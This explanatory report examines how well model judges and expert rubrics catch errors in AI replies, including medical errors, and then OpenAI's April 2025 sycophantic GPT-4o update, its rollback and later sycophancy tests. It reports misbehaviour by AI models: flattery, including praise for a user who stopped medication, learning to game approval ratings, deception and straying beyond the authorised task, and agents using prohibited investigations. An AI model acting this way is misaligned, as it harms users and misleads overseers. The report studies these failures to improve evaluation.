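
Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether automated judges share errors. They compared three language models with Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two "decision models" that return a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. The judges applied the same criteria to essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

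The judges mostly made the same mistakes despite their different designs. The researchers took 84 wrong verdicts about which Jev had been most confident. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often as the cheaper ones.

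The judges' pooled verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of the best single judge. Litvak's AI reviewers, by contrast, found far more planted errors in psychology papers together than separately. This may be because Litvak's reviewers searched a whole paper for anything wrong, whereas the judges all answered the same question about the same text.

Some of the shared "errors" may come from the human ratings. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on material with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria did not mention. On learners' essays, 36.3% of human ratings were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of the ratings from Jev and from each of the three cheaper language models. A model judge need not be this strict, since the Decider, in one of its scoring modes, agreed with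 the human ratings on these essays about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

The wording of a rubric might also push judges in the same direction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this by training a classifier to predict a judge's verdict from the rubric without the reply.

Agreement between automated judges is weak evidence that they are right. If a project sends experts only the replies on which its judges disagree, the experts will never see an error that all the judges share.

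### Dangerous errors that leave the score unchanged

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often medical rubrics miss dangerous errors. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from three medical benchmarks and had another model insert one error into each, without reference to the rubrics. One of the 13 types of error was a wrong dose, such as 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache, twice the usual maximum for a single dose. The judge then scored the original and altered answers with the same rubric.

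Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a pharmacist, read 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or care.

The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie between the two answers. The summary score is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, with each tie counting as half. A rubric that always favoured the original would get 1, and one that did not distinguish between the answers would get 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, so the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the altered answer did. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. It had about two criteria per question in this test, compared with more than eleven for HealthBench.

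The main fault seems to be in what the rubrics cover. When Farrow and colleagues regraded part of the HealthBench data with two other judges, ties were still the most common result. The clinicians all agreed that wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds could change a patient's care, yet these were among the errors the rubrics caught least often. A physician can write a criterion for the dose a user asks about, but not for every other drug a reply might mention.

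Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Criteria for known types of error.** These caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence, but the judge also flagged genuine studies as invented, particularly those published after its training data ended.
- **A search for evidence on each claim.** On 380 pairs with tied scores, this flagged the planted error about 78% of the time. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers.

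Nobody checked whether the flagged claims in the original answers were wrong. Even if most were correct, a pharmacist could use a list of flagged claims to decide which statements to look up first. The experiment also cannot show how often real replies contain errors that a rubric misses, because the researchers planted the errors.

### Clinicians reading without a checklist

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, compared model judges with clinicians who looked for omissions themselves. Clinicians had written 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. They read 540 replies from five models, noted what was missing and rated the possible harm. They judged that 34% of the replies had at least one omission that could cause more than mild harm. Three models then judged whether the same replies were complete, using several kinds of rubric.

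| Judge and rubric | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, three-point scale | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, three-point scale with graded examples | 41% | 51% |
| GPT-5 Mini, five-point scale | 35% | 93% |
| GPT-5 Mini, generated checklist | 34% | 100% |

Llama, using the plain three-point scale, caught almost none of the incomplete replies. GPT-5 Mini caught nearly all of them, but only by flagging almost everything. Flagging every reply without reading it would also give 34% precision and 100% recall. Clinicians using any of these judges would still have to read at least 90% of all replies to find 90% of the incomplete ones.

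Graded examples made Llama flag more replies but barely improved its ability to tell complete ones from incomplete ones. This is a concern for benchmarks such as *Xpertbench*, which gives its judge expert-graded examples, because examples can correct how strictly a judge grades without helping it identify what matters.

When a model judge and a clinician both rated a reply incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was that the reply lacked a warning against weights that could fall on the user's abdomen, while the judge's was that it lacked a warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Both points could be valid, and two clinicians might also have listed different omissions. All three judges are well behind the best current models, so newer ones may do better.

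Free reading has also found serious problems in a model trained on rubric scores. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a practising clinician read 56 replies from the strongest version of the model, judging 34 acceptable and flagging 13 as unsafe or otherwise problematic. Eight could cause serious or life-threatening harm if the user acted on them without further medical advice. Rubric training had evidently not removed such harms, but the totals do not show whether those eight replies had scored well on the rubric, and another clinician might have judged some of them differently.

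### Dividing the work

These results support using model judges for the many specific checks, such as whether a reply states a particular fact. Software can do some checks on its own. In PhysicianBench, described in *InclusionMed* (2026), programs check what an agent did to a patient's record, while rubrics cover its reasoning and notes. An agent must pass every check to succeed in a case.

Experts are still needed to write the criteria and to read some of the replies without using those criteria. Experts who read only the replies that a judge has flagged, as in the study by Pisupati and colleagues, cannot measure the judge's recall. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) avoids this problem by selecting 72 replies for clinicians to read based on the type of question and prompt, without using the judge's verdicts.

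Measuring rare harms requires a much larger sample. Suppose a judge passes 9,500 replies and clinicians read 300 of them at random. If they find three dangerous ones, the best estimate is that the judge passed 95 dangerous replies, but the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 275. At GDPval's pace of an hour per judgement, even that rough estimate would take 300 hours.

None of these studies took replies that a current frontier judge had passed using an expert-written rubric and asked clinicians to check a random sample for any problem, including those outside the rubric. We therefore don't know how much harm the best available combination of judge and rubric misses. There is also little evidence on harm that builds up over a long conversation, because most of the studies scored one reply at a time.

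Rubrics that cover only the final answer can also miss faults in how an agent reached it. In August 2026, Scale Labs reported on CliniCARE-Bench, which tested 16 AI systems on 750 real patient cases. Up to one in five of the correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case authors had explicitly prohibited.

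## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot flatter its users. The company withdrew it within days and published what its pre-release checks had shown, including the doubts of some expert testers. Outsiders can therefore compare the testers' impressions and the scores from the company's checks with what happened when the public used the model.

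OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) is the main source on the update. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with people to win their approval. The updated model praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an example from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

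The model's flattery came partly from a new training signal. OpenAI trains its models on several scores at once, and for this update it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

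### Four checks before release

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Hands-on expert testing | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried more about tone and style |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
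| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |

OpenAI informally calls the hands-on tests "vibe checks". Experienced model designers talk to the new model and judge whether its replies seem helpful and respectful. They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which includes not being sycophantic. They also rely on taste and look for problems that the other checks might miss.

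None of the other checks measured flattery directly. The user trial was an especially weak safeguard because it counted thumbs ratings, which had also helped to train the model. A model that has learned to earn approval through flattery should do well in a trial that measures approval. This is much like rubric gaming, except that the target is users' ratings instead of a rubric.

OpenAI then had to decide whether a subjective objection from some experts was enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well and pleased trial users. It released the update, and now says this was the wrong decision.

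The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What the testers noticed

OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team thought the new version felt off and was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said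 the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem outside the formal tests. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had talked about the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The employees were also speaking after the failure, when they could easily have remembered a vague unease as a clear warning. Test reports written before the release could settle the question, and Georgetown Law asks in its brief what internal reports exist.

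A specific objection is more useful than a vague one because it can lead to a test. A tester who says only that the model feels off gives a manager little to investigate, but if the tester says that it praises everything, the team can show it 50 hopeless business plans and count how many it recommends. After the release, one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

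### Why one case cannot give a detection rate

The episode gives some support to expert critique, because some experts sensed a problem even though the evaluations and the user trial looked good. But it doesn't show that people detect flattery better than an automated test for it would, because OpenAI had no such test in its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy, but also asks what the tests would have shown.

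The user trial's figures also came from people, so the case is partly a disagreement between experts and ordinary users, like the one between trained and general readers of literary excerpts.

OpenAI doesn't say how many testers there were or how many objected. Suppose 20 people test every update, and each independently objects to 5% of harmless updates. About 64% of harmless updates would then draw at least one objection (1 − 0.95²⁰). An objection from "some" testers may be strong evidence of a problem if most of the team shared it, but very weak evidence if only two people did.

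Even a unanimous objection to this update would not show how reliable the testers are in general. For example, two teams might each test 20 updates, two of which turn out to be harmful.

| | Discerning team | Nervous team |
|---|---|---|
| Updates the team objects to | 3 | 12 |
| Harmful updates among them | 2 | 1 |
| Recall | 100% | 50% |
| Precision | 67% | 8% |

Either team could have produced the April episode. To tell them apart, we would need a record of the objections to every update, including those that proved unfounded, and nobody has published such a record. Companies mostly write post-mortems about releases that went wrong, so an unfounded objection to a successful release is unlikely to appear in one. If a company withholds an update because its testers object, the public never finds out whether the testers were right.

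The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the restored version as one of them. They do not report whether the experts had objected to it. Either the experts missed a milder form of the same fault, or they objected and OpenAI overruled them on both updates.

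### Have expert objections stopped a release since?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch. Qualitative evidence could be enough, even if user metrics looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
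- The release process would include tests for sycophancy, and OpenAI would improve its other evaluations and user trials.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter statement, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

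The clearest sign of change is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but fell short on staying within its authorised task and telling users what work it had done. In Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026), Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and having it persist when the task becomes difficult.

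OpenAI stopped a release because of a model's behaviour, as it had promised, but this decision was easier than the one in April 2025. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, researchers flagged problematic behaviour, and internal evaluations also found more deception than in the earlier model. Because the evaluations supported the researchers' concerns, the case does not show whether OpenAI would now hold back a model that scored well but felt wrong to its testers.

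The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's expert advisory board on well-being also unanimously opposed a planned "adult mode" for erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and that the company put the project on hold indefinitely. But investors and employees had objected too, and the age-checking system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The Next Web (2026) adds that engineers struggled to filter out illegal sexual scenarios. The advisers' opposition may have contributed to the decision, but we can't tell whether it would have been enough on its own. They were also objecting to a planned feature rather than criticising particular replies.

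### How OpenAI measures flattery now

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model that August, gives two measurements of sycophancy. In the first, models replied to a fixed set of messages resembling real ChatGPT traffic, and each model received a score, where lower is better.

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
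| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

The other measurement used a random sample of replies to real users in an early trial. Sycophancy was 69% less common in the fast model's replies to free users than in GPT-4o's, and 75% less common in its replies to paying users.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a training signal for GPT-5, so the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the score detects. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), Adler warned that training might teach a model to avoid flattery only when it would be obvious. The sample of real replies shows that the improvement was not limited to a fixed set of test messages, but if the same kind of grader scored both, it could have missed the same subtle flattery in both.

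Later tests focus on the harm excessive agreement can do. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced test sets for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for mental health, both scored by model judges. The following month, it reported that it had added both subjects to its standard pre-release safety review. The mental-health tests cover users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan could still pass both sets, because neither covers flattery of healthy users who don't depend on the chatbot.

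Testing a whole conversation can reveal harm that builds up gradually. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user responded to the model throughout a conversation and graders checked every reply. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant. A trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI said it would investigate why the two methods gave different results.

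Experts now write some of the criteria in advance. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* describes MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 invented conversations to which more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists contributed. Two specialists independently wrote criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. Some criteria cover whether the chatbot helps a user to test beliefs against reality, which is close to the opposite of endorsing a delusion. OpenAI designed the test and published the results, and one of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, applies the criteria.

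Outside groups have found some evidence of progress. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Human reviewers on Project Lily still mark replies down for everyday flattery.

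### Other disagreements between people and scores

A year after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a post-mortem on a less harmful habit. It reports that OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and that no evaluation score had dropped. After GPT-5.1 was released, users complained that it was overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but the company did not consider this especially alarming.

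ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins grew worse, and a later count helped to find the source. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which were about 78 times as frequent in its replies as in the rest. Training for that personality had given higher scores to replies with creature words, and the habit had spread to replies that didn't use the personality. People noticed the fault first, but they needed automated counts to measure it and trace the cause. Employees also noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

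Human review can also make an automated warning seem less serious. In tests for the GPT-5 system card, the fast model broke the rules on exploitative sexual content significantly more often than GPT-4o. OpenAI's researchers read the replies and judged the violations low in severity. They may be right, but the card gives no examples for readers to check.

In another test for the same card, the human reviewers seem to have been wrong more often than the model judge. OpenAI used a judge with web access to find factual errors in ChatGPT's replies, then had people independently check claims the judge had extracted. The people and the judge agreed on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the judge tended to identify more of the real errors. OpenAI does not report in the card how often each side was right or whether the reviewers knew the subjects. The people also saw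 only claims the judge had extracted, so the comparison cannot measure what share of all the errors the judge found.
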